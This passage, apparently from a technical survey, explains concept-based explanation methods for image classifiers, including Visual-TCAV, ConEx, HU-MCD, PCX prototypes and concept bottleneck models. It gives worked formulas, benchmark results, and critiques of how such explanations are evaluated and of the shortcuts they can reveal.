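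Dreyer, Hufe and Berend (2025) address that second half of the problem in *From What to How*. They estimate how much each autoencoder feature in CLIP contributes to an individual prediction, and score how well the feature's meaning fits what one would expect for that prediction. A feature with a high contribution and a poor fit deserves a closer look. Across several versions of CLIP, they found hundreds of surprising features, many linked to ambiguous words, compound nouns, lettering in the image or quirks of the dataset. Unlike following up channels one at a time, as in the case of the safe, this search doesn't require a suspicious heatmap to start from.

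## Locating named concepts in an image

CRP starts from a channel inside the network, which a person names at the end. In other methods, an analyst or a language model first chooses a named concept to look for, such as "red spot" or "yellow beak", and the method then finds where in the image the network responds to it. This way, people don't have to interpret cropped photographs. However, a CAV can pick up something that usually accompanies the feature, as the CAV for CEOs did with pinstripes. The map then shows the wrong thing, even though its label seems right.

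### From example images to a concept map

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) extends TCAV to explain a single photograph. The user still has to supply pictures of the concept, for example 30 striped things from an image search engine. The CAV is the average activation for these pictures minus the average for random pictures, usually 500 of them.

At this stage the CAV has a separate number for every channel at every position. Where the stripes happened to be in the example pictures doesn't matter, so the method averages over positions and keeps one weight pₖ for each channel k. For a new photograph, the concept map is

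M = max(0, Σₖ pₖAₖ),

where Aₖ is the channel's grid of activations. This is the Grad-CAM formula, except that the weights come from the example pictures instead of the derivatives of a class score. The map for "striped" is therefore the same whether one is asking about zebras or tigers. *CE-FAM* (2025) is closer to Grad-CAM, since it uses the derivatives of a concept's predicted score.

Visual-TCAV sets the brightness scale by computing maps for the user's example images and for random images. A value of 1 means the network responds about as strongly as it typically does to the examples, and 0 means it responds no more than it does to random images.

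The map shows that the concept is present but not that it affected the prediction. To estimate its effect, De Santis and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the layer's activations. They raise all the activations from zero to their actual values in 300 small steps, and multiply each activation by the average derivative of the class score along the way. The results add up to the difference between the image's score and the score with every activation at zero. The concept's attribution is then

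Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ (Σₖ pₖ IGₖ,ᵢⱼ),

where IGₖ,ᵢⱼ is the result for channel k at position (i, j), and the method has rescaled all three quantities and removed their negative values. A position therefore counts only if the concept is present there, and a channel counts only if it is associated with the concept. Two concepts in the same place can have quite different attributions. Unlike the channel contributions in CRP, however, they need not add up to the class score, because concepts such as "striped" and "black and white" may share channels.

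In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an ox "dalmatian". The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

De Santis and colleagues also tested the attributions against an approximate ground truth, using the same three classes as the cab-caption experiment. They tagged some of the training pictures with a letter in a coloured square of random size and position, using "Z" for zebras, "T" for taxis and "C" for cucumbers. They trained five networks, on datasets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures tagged, and then tested them on pictures with the wrong tags. If a network still classified a cucumber tagged "T" as a cucumber, it had relied more on the cucumber, and if it classified the picture as a taxi, it had relied more on the tag.

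The attributions mostly matched these results. As the "T" tag increasingly misled the networks about cucumbers, its attribution rose and the cucumber's fell. TCAV scores for the objects were very similar in the first four networks, although the objects' importance varied a lot. All four networks could still recognise objects, with over 95% accuracy on untagged pictures, and TCAV doesn't measure how steeply a concept raises the score.

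The network trained only on tagged pictures ignored the "Z" and classified anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" an attribution of almost zero. But the missing tags have no location to highlight, so a user could not have learned the network's actual rule from the maps. Visual-TCAV also discards negative attributions for networks with more than two classes, so it cannot show that a concept counted against a class.

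### How ConEx builds an explanation

De Santis and colleagues consider the main limitation of their method to be the effort of collecting example images. ConEx, which Elisha and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, automates the collection. GPT-4o, a language model, proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "long sharp beak", "yellow legs" and "s-shaped neck" for the green heron. GroundedSAM, a segmentation model that outlines whatever a short text describes, then looks for each attribute in photographs of the class. ConEx keeps a concept if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of the photographs and the outlines cover enough of the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

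The CAV for a concept k is again a difference of two means,

vₖ = μₖ⁺ − μₖ⁻,

but the averages are over 100 outlined segments that show the concept and 100 segments that show other concepts, instead of whole pictures. To avoid the artificial edges of a grey background, ConEx passes the outline through the network along with the image and, at each layer, keeps only activations that come from pixels inside it. At the first layer, it fills a narrow border with the average of neighbouring pixels so that the outline doesn't shrink.

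Averaging the CAV over positions gives a weight cₕ for each channel h, as in Visual-TCAV. The presence map is

Pₖ = min(1, max(0, Σₕ cₕAₕ) / nₖ),

where nₖ is the highest value that the weighted sum reaches for the average positive example. ConEx multiplies this map by the relevance Rₕ that LRP assigns to the channels for the class in question:

Iₖ = Pₖ · Σₕ max(0, cₕ)Rₕ.

The result, Iₖ, is the concept's importance map.

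Suppose a photograph shows a flicker beside some red berries, and the chosen layer has only two channels, one for red and one for dots. For the concept "red spot", the red channel has a weight of 2 and the dot channel has a weight of −1, and nₖ is 10.

| Place | Red activation | Dots activation | Presence | Relevance of red | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 |
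| Torso | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Berries | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

For the head, presence is (2 × 5 − 1 × 2)/10 = 0.8, and importance is 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 3.2. The berries score as a red spot but have no relevance for "flicker", so they disappear from the importance map. The torso disappears because the concept isn't there.

ConEx then has to combine the maps of several concepts. It blanks the region where a concept's presence is above the map's average and measures how far the class probability falls:

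wₖ = (p − p₋ₖ) / p.

Here p is the original probability and p₋ₖ is the probability after blanking. In the example, the average presence is about 0.47, so ConEx blanks both the head and the berries. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.36, the weight wₖ is 0.54/0.90 = 0.6. The final map is the sum of wₖIₖ over all the class's concepts. At the head, "red spot" adds 0.6 × 3.2 = 1.92 to the map.

The weight reflects the importance of a region more than that of a concept. Blanking the head removes the eye and the beak along with the red spot, so if the network relied on the eye, "red spot" would still get a high weight. "Black eyes" would get a similar weight because its region is nearly the same. The importance maps can still distinguish the two concepts, because they use different channels, but the weights mostly cannot.

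ConEx also scores each concept for a whole class by adding up the values in its importance map for each image and averaging the totals over the class's images. Such a score might show that "blue eyes" consistently matters for Siberian huskies.

### Benchmark results

Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with eight saliency methods on three convolutional networks and three datasets (ImageNet, birds and dogs). ConEx had the best insertion and deletion scores in all nine combinations of network and dataset. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored 59.11 on insertion, where higher is better, and 8.49 on deletion, where lower is better. IIA, a gradient-based method from some of the same researchers, came second with 58.03 and 9.53. Grad-CAM scored 54.81 and 12.74.

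The method beat IIA on insertion in all nine comparisons, by between about 0.5 and 1.3 points. The results have no margins of error, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a lead in every comparison. The lead does depend on the settings, however. Insertion fell to 57.41 when the researchers raised both thresholds for keeping concepts to 40%, and to 56.81 when they lowered them to 5% and 10%. Both drops were larger than the method's usual lead over IIA, though this test used a smaller sample of images, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

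FunnyBirds is a benchmark of computer-generated birds with five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A program can produce the same bird without its wings, so the network receives a complete picture instead of one with a hole. Explanations get three scores, each with a maximum of 1, for covering the parts that matter (completeness), ranking them correctly (correctness) and distinguishing between classes (contrastivity). ConEx scored 0.78, 0.64 and 0.92. The best scores among the other methods were 0.76, 0.61 and 0.88.

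The correctness score of 0.64 is less impressive than it looks, because an explanation unrelated to the network would score about 0.5. The score equals ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation between each part's importance in the explanation and the fall in the class score when that part is missing. A score of 0.64 therefore corresponds to a ρ of only 0.28, compared with 0.22 for the next best method. ConEx also received the five parts as its concepts, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the language model and GroundedSAM would have found them.

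The researchers also tested other saliency methods in place of LRP as the source of relevance. One was SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by comparing many combinations of present and missing regions. The table shows how each method performed alone and inside ConEx, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Source of relevance | Insertion alone | Insertion in ConEx | Deletion alone | Deletion in ConEx |
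|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 | 12.68 | 8.92 |
| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 | 15.49 | 9.84 |
| IIA | 58.39 | 58.96 | 9.48 | 8.65 |
| LRP | not listed | 59.21 | not listed | 8.34 |

All three methods improved, and SHAP, the weakest, improved most. It started more than ten points behind IIA on insertion and ended two points behind. So the steps ConEx adds have a large effect on the score, and the choice of saliency method matters much less with them.

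Another ablation changed only how ConEx builds its CAVs, using the procedures of other methods instead. With Visual-TCAV's procedure, which uses whole pictures, insertion fell to 56.98 and deletion worsened to 10.61. This supports building CAVs from segments. The ablation is the only comparison between ConEx and Visual-TCAV, because Visual-TCAV explains one concept at a time and an insertion test on a single concept would unfairly disadvantage it.

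### Masking in both the method and the test

ConEx sets its concept weights by blanking regions and measuring the fall in the class probability. The deletion test works the same way, so it is not a fully independent check on the method. If a large hole over the head lowers the probability for reasons unrelated to the bird, the head still gets a high weight, and the deletion test then appears to confirm that the head was important.

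This circularity is only partial. RISE derives its whole map from masked images, yet it scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM on both tests, so using masks does not guarantee a good result. ConEx uses blanking only to set one weight per concept, while the order of the pixels within a concept's region depends on presence and relevance. Elisha and colleagues repeated their evaluation with several substitutes for the missing pixels, including noise, blur and patches from other photographs, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one particular substitute, but both the method and the test still relied on removing regions.

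The ablation with Grad-CAM adds the concept maps and the blanking weights at the same time, so the rise from 54.92 to 58.68 could come from either. A simple check would be to keep the concept maps and give every concept the same weight. The published ablations vary the saliency method, the CAVs, the thresholds, the layer and the number of examples, but they don't include this check. Another useful test would be to run the whole procedure on arbitrary regions in place of concepts. If those regions scored nearly as well, the improvement would have little to do with concepts such as beaks or feathers.

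As with CRP, even a non-circular test could not show that the names are correct. GroundedSAM uses the names as search terms at the start, but none of the later formulas include them, so swapping "yellow beak" and "black eyes" in a finished explanation would not change its scores.

Elisha and colleagues also argue that the high scores confirm that ConEx excludes spurious correlations. But a faithful explanation should show spurious correlations if the model relies on them. For example, a map of the safe with the watermark should highlight the watermark if the network used it.

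### Does the vector match its name?

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested whether an accurate CAV represents its concept. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained a linear classifier on a ResNet-50's activations and collected pictures that it wrongly accepted, such as pictures without a horse that it classified as "horse". They then trained a second classifier with these mistakes as its positive examples, so the second "horse" classifier never saw a horse. On new pictures, the second classifier still detected the intended concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction).

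This happens because horses usually stand in fields. To test how much the CAVs depended on such surroundings, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones. For CAVs made by subtracting means and averaging over positions, as in Visual-TCAV, accuracy fell from 82% to 54%, barely better than guessing. Only about 16% of the positive evidence for a concept came from the region that contained the object. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the edited pictures looked strange, but maps of the CAVs also highlighted the surroundings. The "car" vector responded to roads, and the "building" vector often responded to an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

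CAVs trained to match the object's outline did better, with 61% accuracy on the random backgrounds. This gives some support to ConEx's use of segments, although Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did not test ConEx itself. Elisha and colleagues propose measuring how well a CAV fits its concept by the average cosine similarity between the CAV and the activations of new segments that show the concept. For a ResNet-50, the result was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the best older method. But GroundedSAM also found the new segments. If it regularly outlines the whole head when asked for a beak, the CAV and the new segments will both represent heads, and the similarity will be high even though the CAV doesn't fit the concept of a beak.

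*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) includes a more useful control, which compares the heatmap for a correct name with the heatmap for a wrong one. For the indigo bunting, these names were "blue-gray body" and "red face". The researchers measured how well each heatmap overlapped with the outline of the object. An equally good map for the wrong name would mean that the method was locating birds in general, regardless of the name.

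Names from a language model can also be reasonable and still miss what the classifier uses. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, have a language model propose 25 short descriptions per class. CLIP then scores how well each description fits each place in a picture, which a program marks with a red circle. The method holds these scores fixed and learns one activation pattern per description:

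activations ≈ S · Wᵀ,

where S contains the scores and W the patterns. For a new picture, it finds the mixture of patterns that best reproduces the network's activations at each position, and the amounts form the concept heatmaps.

On photographs of skin lesions, the heatmaps mostly fell on the lesion's border and the surrounding skin. The heatmap for "irregular shape" formed a ring around a mole and left out the pigmented centre. Adding the concepts back restored the prediction almost perfectly, with an insertion score of 0.98 out of 1, but removing them had only a moderate effect. The deletion score, where higher is better, was 0.418, compared with 0.954 for a network that classified eye diseases. Akash and colleagues conclude that the classifier was using texture inside the lesion that the named concepts barely covered, which the insertion score alone would not have revealed.

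Subtracting two means also assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, use a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras to explain why it may not. Suppose the network places the four classes at the corners of a square, with tigers at (0, 0), zebras at (1, 1), lions at (1, 0) and cows at (0, 1). The classes are easy to separate, and the striped animals form two clear clusters. But the striped and plain animals have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so the CAV for "striped" is zero. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region, which can consist of several clusters, and use it to draw saliency maps for the concept.

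### Vision transformers

ConEx produces localised maps only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, it averages the middle-layer activations of the patches that overlap a segment, and uses the resulting CAVs to score concepts for whole classes. The CAVs also fit their concepts less well for transformers, with a similarity of 0.53 for a standard transformer against 0.68 for the ResNet-50.

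Elisha and colleagues give two reasons for the missing maps. The first is that information mixes between patches, which also put the "despair" feature on a patch of floor. The second is that the patches are large, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so the edge between two of them may cut through a small beak. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) adds that researchers must choose a substitute for a convolutional channel's grid, and that each choice changes what the heatmap means mathematically.

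Akash and colleagues applied their method to a transformer anyway. The insertion score was again 0.98, but the heatmaps were diffuse and often in the wrong place. The heatmap for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded", which is hardly a visible feature, highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. Concepts defined by colour, such as a banana's "yellow peel", did somewhat better. The deletion score was almost zero, but this is partly because the classifier makes its prediction from a separate summary token, which the test left intact.

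The problem may be easier to solve if the method does not use the same vector for every picture. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) derives a separate target for each picture from the patches with the strongest signals for the concept, then traces which parts of the input produced that target. The resulting maps generally matched the true concept regions better than maps based on one global concept vector. Like the presence map in ConEx, they show where the concept is, but not how much it contributed to a class score.

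### Discovering concepts before naming them

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) also builds concepts from image segments, but without a list of names. Its method, HU-MCD, uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects and parts without being told what to look for. SAM divides 400 photographs of a class into segments, and the network processes each segment with much the same masking technique that ConEx later used. A clustering algorithm then groups segments with similar activations. One group might consist of wheels and another of patches of grass.

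Each group becomes a subspace with several dimensions instead of a single direction, so a concept can vary in more than one way. Whatever the concepts do not cover goes into a remainder. The method looks at the last hidden layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the score splits exactly:

w · φ = Σₖ w · φₖ + w · φᵣ.

Here φ is the activation vector, w contains the class weights, φₖ is the part of φ that belongs to concept k, and φᵣ is the remainder. If the score is 10 and the concepts contribute 5, 2 and 1, the remainder contributes 2, so the user can see that the concepts leave a fifth of the score unexplained. ConEx has no remainder term, so it does not show when its list of attributes leaves out something important.

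Grobrügge and colleagues tested HU-MCD on ten ImageNet classes by masking and revealing its concepts in order of importance. It did better than the original MCD and ACE, an older segment-based method, though its lead over MCD was small in places. The test relies on masking, as it does for ConEx. However, HU-MCD's importance scores are calculated by splitting the class score, without measuring the effect of removing a region.

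One of the concepts it found for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. A language model asked to describe a tailed frog is unlikely to mention hands, and ConEx's requirement that concepts cover part of the object makes it less likely to include anything in the background. Analysts looking for unknown shortcuts therefore have a good reason to start with the segments. If an analyst already suspects that a network relies on lipstick to classify faces, Visual-TCAV can test that directly.

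A person still has to work out what the segments in each group have in common. Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people a highlighted region and asked which of five groups it belonged to. Participants chose correctly 70% of the time for HU-MCD, 43% for ACE and 31% for MCD. They considered 67% of HU-MCD's groups recognisable and could not readily name the rest. Elisha and colleagues later reused the region-matching task for ConEx. The exact split of the class score works only at the last hidden layer. For earlier layers, Grobrügge and colleagues suggest approximating the rest of the network with a linear model, but the contributions would then add up to the approximation's score.

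## Comparing a prediction with typical predictions of its class

CRP calculates channel contributions for one photograph at a time, so a user who learns that red spots supplied 10% of a flicker's score can't tell whether that is normal for flickers. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). PCX collects the contributions for all the training images of a class, finds the typical patterns among them, and compares each new prediction with the closest pattern. CRP's concept heatmaps and reference images then illustrate the channels involved.

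*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that heatmaps for individual predictions cannot show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. An earlier method, SpRAy (2019), therefore searches a whole dataset for patterns by sorting the heatmaps of many images into clusters. This works best for features that always appear in the same place. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied SpRAy to a network that classifies skin lesions. Photographs containing a ruler did not form a cluster when the researchers compared heatmaps, but did when they compared the relevance of internal channels, as PCX does.

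### From training images to prototypes

For every training image of a class, PCX passes the class score back to a chosen layer and adds up each channel's relevance over all positions. It then divides by the total absolute relevance, so that confident and hesitant predictions are comparable:

νᵢ = Rᵢ / Σⱼ |Rⱼ|.

If the layer has 512 channels, each image becomes a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a space with 512 dimensions. The points for one class may form several clouds. Flamingos photographed from close up might form one, for example, and flamingos standing in water another. PCX describes the clouds of class k with a mixture of Gaussians, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve:

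pₖ(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Cᵢ).

Here λᵢ is the weight of cloud i and μᵢ is its centre. The weights add up to 1. The covariance matrix Cᵢ describes how widely each channel's relevance varies and which channels vary together. The analyst chooses the number of clouds, and a standard algorithm fits the rest.

Each cloud is a prediction prototype, a typical pattern of concept use for the class. It describes a whole prediction, unlike the part prototypes in some models with built-in explanations, which are stored image patches. The cloud's centre is an average that may not match any real image, so PCX shows the training image closest to it.

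For a new image, the program calculates the same list of numbers, finds the prototype under which that list is most likely, and subtracts the prototype's centre:

Δ = ν − μᵢ.

A large positive entry means the network overused a concept compared with the prototype, and a large negative entry means it underused the concept. The logarithm of pₖ(ν) measures how typical the prediction is of the class as a whole, and a low value indicates an outlier.

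### The flamingo

Dreyer and colleagues describe a flamingo photograph whose likelihood was slightly lower than usual. The network had relied on feathers, red colour and water. The figures in this table are invented, and the layer's other channels account for the remaining relevance.

| Concept | New photograph | Prototype: standing in water | Difference | Prototype: close-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
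| Feather | 12% | 12% | 0 | 15% | −3 |
| Red colour | 6% | 10% | −4 | 16% | −10 |
| Water | 14% | 10% | +4 | 1% | +13 |

The photograph is closer to the prototype of flamingos standing in water. The network used feathers as much as in that prototype, red less and water more. The real example had the same pattern, and Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the photograph contained an unusual amount of water and that the bird was less red than expected. The second conclusion is less certain because the numbers are shares of a fixed total, so heavy use of water lowers the share of red even if the bird is as red as any other.

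The significance of a four-point difference depends on the spread. Suppose that red and water each have a standard deviation of two percentage points. The photograph is then two standard deviations from the centre on both. If the two concepts vary independently, the squared distance is 2² + 2² = 8. But flamingos that are farther away leave more room for water, so the two concepts might have a correlation of −0.6. The general formula, ΔᵀC⁻¹Δ, then gives 5, so the photograph is less unusual. A photograph with four points more of both red and water would have a squared distance of 20. The covariance matrix therefore allows PCX to detect unusual combinations of concepts as well as unusual amounts.

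Unlike a saliency map, PCX can also report that an expected concept is missing, because it shows up as a negative difference.

### Why PCX uses relevances

A simpler method would be to compare activations, but a channel can be active without contributing to the class score.

Dreyer and colleagues compared relevances with activations on three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using five tests:

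- Faithfulness: they switched off channels in the order of importance given by the nearest prototype and measured how far the class score fell.
- Stability: they fitted the prototypes again on different subsets of the data and measured how similar the results were.
- Sparseness: they measured how far each prototype concentrates on a few concepts.
- Coverage: they fitted eight prototypes to eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and measured how often new images were matched to the right one. Guessing would score 12.5.
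- Outlier detection: they measured how well the likelihood separates those eight classes from five others in the same family. Guessing would score 50.

The table shows the results, averaged over layers. Higher is better in every row. The activation columns use each channel's highest activation.

| Test | VGG-16, relevance | VGG-16, activation | ResNet-18, relevance | ResNet-18, activation | EfficientNet, relevance | EfficientNet, activation |
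|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Stability | 91.7 | 99.3 | 90.6 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 99.1 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 | 7.1 | 36.6 | 4.9 | 37.0 | 9.8 |
| Coverage | 56.4 | 27.5 | 66.5 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 | 54.3 | 78.8 | 57.7 | 82.8 | 57.3 |

Relevances were much better than activations at separating classes, slightly more faithful and somewhat less stable. Part of their advantage in coverage probably comes from starting each backward pass from the score of one class, which gives relevances information about the chosen class that activations lack. Two images with identical activations would still get different relevances if one pass started from "lynx" and the other from "cougar".

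Coverage also depends on the LRP rule. These results come from the basic rule with a small constant in the denominator. A mixture of rules similar to the one Achtibat and colleagues used for their heatmaps scored only 42.3, 56.5 and 50.2. The rules that make the cleanest heatmaps are therefore not the best for recognising typical predictions.

### Mislabelled images and shortcuts in ImageNet

Dreyer and colleagues fitted eight prototypes per class. Many showed harmless variety, such as brown, white and black hens, but others revealed wrong labels. ImageNet's creators collected the photographs by keyword search, so ambiguous names brought in the wrong objects. The class "tiger cat" had a prototype made up of tigers. "Lacewing", an insect, included Leopard Lacewing butterflies, and "passenger car", meaning a railway carriage, included buses.

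Some prototypes relied on things that accompany the object, such as dogs that appear with tennis balls and fences in front of white wolves. The classes "milk can" and "Windsor tie" had prototypes that relied on blur, because many of their training images had low resolution. In the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, cropping had removed the head and helmet from some images, and the network relied on the uniform instead.

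The class "carton" had two problems. With a single prototype, its most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark. The network also used the cat as evidence for "carton" in a group of outliers, photographs of cats sitting in cartons. These photographs received their own prototype once the researchers allowed more prototypes. The network gave them a high probability of being cartons, so a search for uncertain predictions would have missed them.

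*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that earlier work had already used SpRAy to find the watermark shortcut in the same version of VGG-16, so PCX passed a useful test by finding it again. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Mark My Words*. They added random strings of Chinese characters to 998 images and recorded how the class scores of 20 networks responded. Nearly all the networks had some class scores that were sensitive to the characters, and one network had 285 such scores. The affected classes included "safe", where CRP had also found a watermark.

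### A roof window detected as a car

Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) extended PCX beyond classification in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*. They used drone images of a flood and two networks, one that outlines flooded areas and one that draws boxes around cars. For the car detector, the backward pass starts from the score of a single box, so each detected car gets its own list of concept relevances.

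Heydari and colleagues fitted four prototypes to the car detections in the training images. Two represented white and dark passenger cars, and a third represented red ambulances. The fourth represented blurry cars and covered 11% of the detections. Its pattern of concept use was almost the opposite of the average, with a cosine similarity of −0.98. They suggest warning the user whenever a new detection matches this prototype.

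In one validation image, the network detected a white car where there was only a roof window. PCX flagged the detection as an outlier because the network had relied much more than usual on a concept that the researchers call "white vehicle side windows". This suggests that the network confused the roof window with the side window of a car.

However, the concept's name may be too specific. The car prototypes came from the first block of the network, where channels usually respond only to simple patterns. If the explanation of the roof window used the same layer, the channel was probably responding to something like a dark patch with a bright border. Its reference images would show car windows because this pattern mattered most for detecting cars there. This would also explain why the prototypes differ mainly in colour and sharpness.

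The study is a pilot, and this is its only example of PCX exposing a mistake. The detector made many mistakes. Its F1 score for cars, which combines missed cars and false detections, was only 0.571, where 1 is perfect. To judge whether PCX would help an emergency service, we would need to know how many of the false detections it flagged and how many real cars it also flagged.

### Unusual is not the same as wrong

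There is good evidence that typicality is related to reliability. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) sorted predictions by the network's confidence and by how atypical the input was. Among predictions with similar confidence, those for atypical inputs were less accurate, so the network was more overconfident about them. For instance, a network may confidently label a toy hog although its training data contained nothing like it. The paper's measure of atypicality uses activations, but the results support checking typicality as well as confidence.

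Many unusual predictions are correct. Dreyer and colleagues show four correct predictions that PCX flagged as outliers: an ostrich behind a fence, a bald eagle hanging from a ceiling as an exhibit, a very blurry ambulance, and a tiger cat asleep on a blanket with a jaguar pattern. The explanations made sense. For example, the concepts for cat eyes were underused because the cat's eyes were closed. But the prototype closest to this cat was one of the mislabelled tigers, so the comparison partly reflected an error in the training data. Pahde and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where an outlier may reflect valid but rarely needed reasoning, and an expert has to decide whether it does.

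Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether PCX can recognise images from unrelated datasets, such as photographs of rooms given to a network that classifies birds. For bird networks, PCX scored 98.0 on average, compared with 92.0 for the best of three established methods, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one of the established methods did slightly better (99.6 against 99.1, and 89.5 against 87.2). PCX has the advantage that users can investigate its failures. For example, it classed a blurry image as a typical Windsor tie, and comparing the image with the prototype showed that they shared the concept of blur.

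Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025), in *NERO*, tested a similar idea on endoscopy images. They trained networks only on healthy or normal findings, then measured how far the relevances for other images were from the class averages. Their method, which also uses some information from activations, ranked among the top three of eleven in all four comparisons. But on the harder of the two datasets, a threshold that correctly classified 95% of the images in one group misclassified roughly three quarters of those in the other.

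Unfamiliar images can also look typical. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard measure of distance between activations scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is chance. The training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Li and colleagues did not test PCX, but it has the same problem, because if a dog produces the same activations as a cat and the network classifies both as cats, their relevances are also the same.

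### When a shortcut is typical

If a shortcut is common in the training data, predictions that rely on it are typical. A new photograph of a carton with a Chinese watermark would match the carton prototype well, so PCX would not flag the prediction as unusual. Dreyer and colleagues therefore recommend examining the prototypes before using them to check new predictions.

Pahde and colleagues tested this with shortcuts they had planted. In the clearest case, which used heart recordings instead of images, they added a burst of constant noise to half the recordings of one condition. When they added the noise to every test recording, the network's false-positive rate for that condition rose from 0 to 43%, so it had learned the shortcut. The affected recordings formed a coherent group but did not look like outliers. PCX gave them a separate prototype, which covered exactly 50% of the data. It also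 produced prototypes for timestamps added to endoscopy images and for artificially brightened chest X-rays.

The method was less successful with a real shortcut. Patients with an enlarged heart are more likely to have a pacemaker, and a network can use the pacemaker to predict the condition. None of the prototypes clearly isolated the X-rays with pacemakers. Instead, a channel that seemed to respond to pacemakers and similar objects had high relevance in all of them. Comparing the prototypes would not reveal such a shortcut, so someone also has to look at the concepts they share.

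### How many prototypes, and which image to show

The number of prototypes affects what a user sees. With one prototype for "fireboat", Dreyer and colleagues got boats spraying water. With four, they got separate groups for boats without fountains and boats with fountains of varying strength. More prototypes improved coverage and outlier detection but made the results less stable, while faithfulness hardly changed. None of these measures determines the right number, and the paper leaves automatic selection to later work. The number chosen therefore partly determines whether the cats in cartons count as outliers or as a typical kind of carton.

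More prototypes also leave fewer images for each. A covariance matrix for 512 channels has more than 130,000 separate entries, while the bird dataset has about 30 training images per class. That is too few to determine the matrix, so the fitting software fills in the rest with assumptions. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when there is little data. This did little harm on the bird dataset, since a simpler version that uses only the distance to the centre scored 97.1 at recognising unrelated images, almost as high as the full method.

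The training image that PCX displays illustrates a pattern shared by many images, and it did not necessarily influence the model. Removing the displayed flamingo image and retraining the network would probably change very little, because many similar images would remain. A user may also focus on the wrong feature of the image, such as the bird's pose, although the list of overused and underused concepts makes this less likely than with a photograph alone.

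## Models that predict from located concepts and prototypes

CRP, ConEx and PCX are post-hoc methods, so researchers have to check their explanations by switching off channels or covering regions. Another approach is to build a model that can predict only from concepts or examples, so that the explanation contains the numbers the model used. Most of these hybrids build on two designs, the concept bottleneck model and ProtoPNet.

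### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model scores a list of named concepts in an image, then predicts the label from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

y = f(g(x)),

where g turns the image x into concept scores and f turns the scores into a label. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one of its layers to have one neuron per concept and train each neuron to match its concept. Somebody must therefore label the concepts in the training images, though not in new ones.

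The two parts can learn separately, with f learning from the true concept labels, or f can learn from g's imperfect predictions. Both parts can also learn together, which lets the network adjust its concept scores if that helps it predict the label.

Koh and colleagues tested these models on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, and on knee X-rays, with 10 clinical findings such as bone spurs. On the birds, the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of the photographs and the separately trained one 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis, the joint model's typical error was slightly lower than the ordinary network's, at 0.418 grades against 0.441.

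The main benefit is that people can edit the concept scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change the bone spur score, and f recalculates the grade. When the bottleneck holds raw scores instead of yes-or-no answers, she needs numbers that stand for "present" and "absent". According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the usual choices are the 95th and 5th percentiles of the neuron's values, respectively.

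Such an edit shows how the model uses a concept, but the concept may not cause the disease. For example, Koh and colleagues note that swelling could help predict arthritis without causing it. Edits also make sense only if the model's scores accurately track the real concepts.

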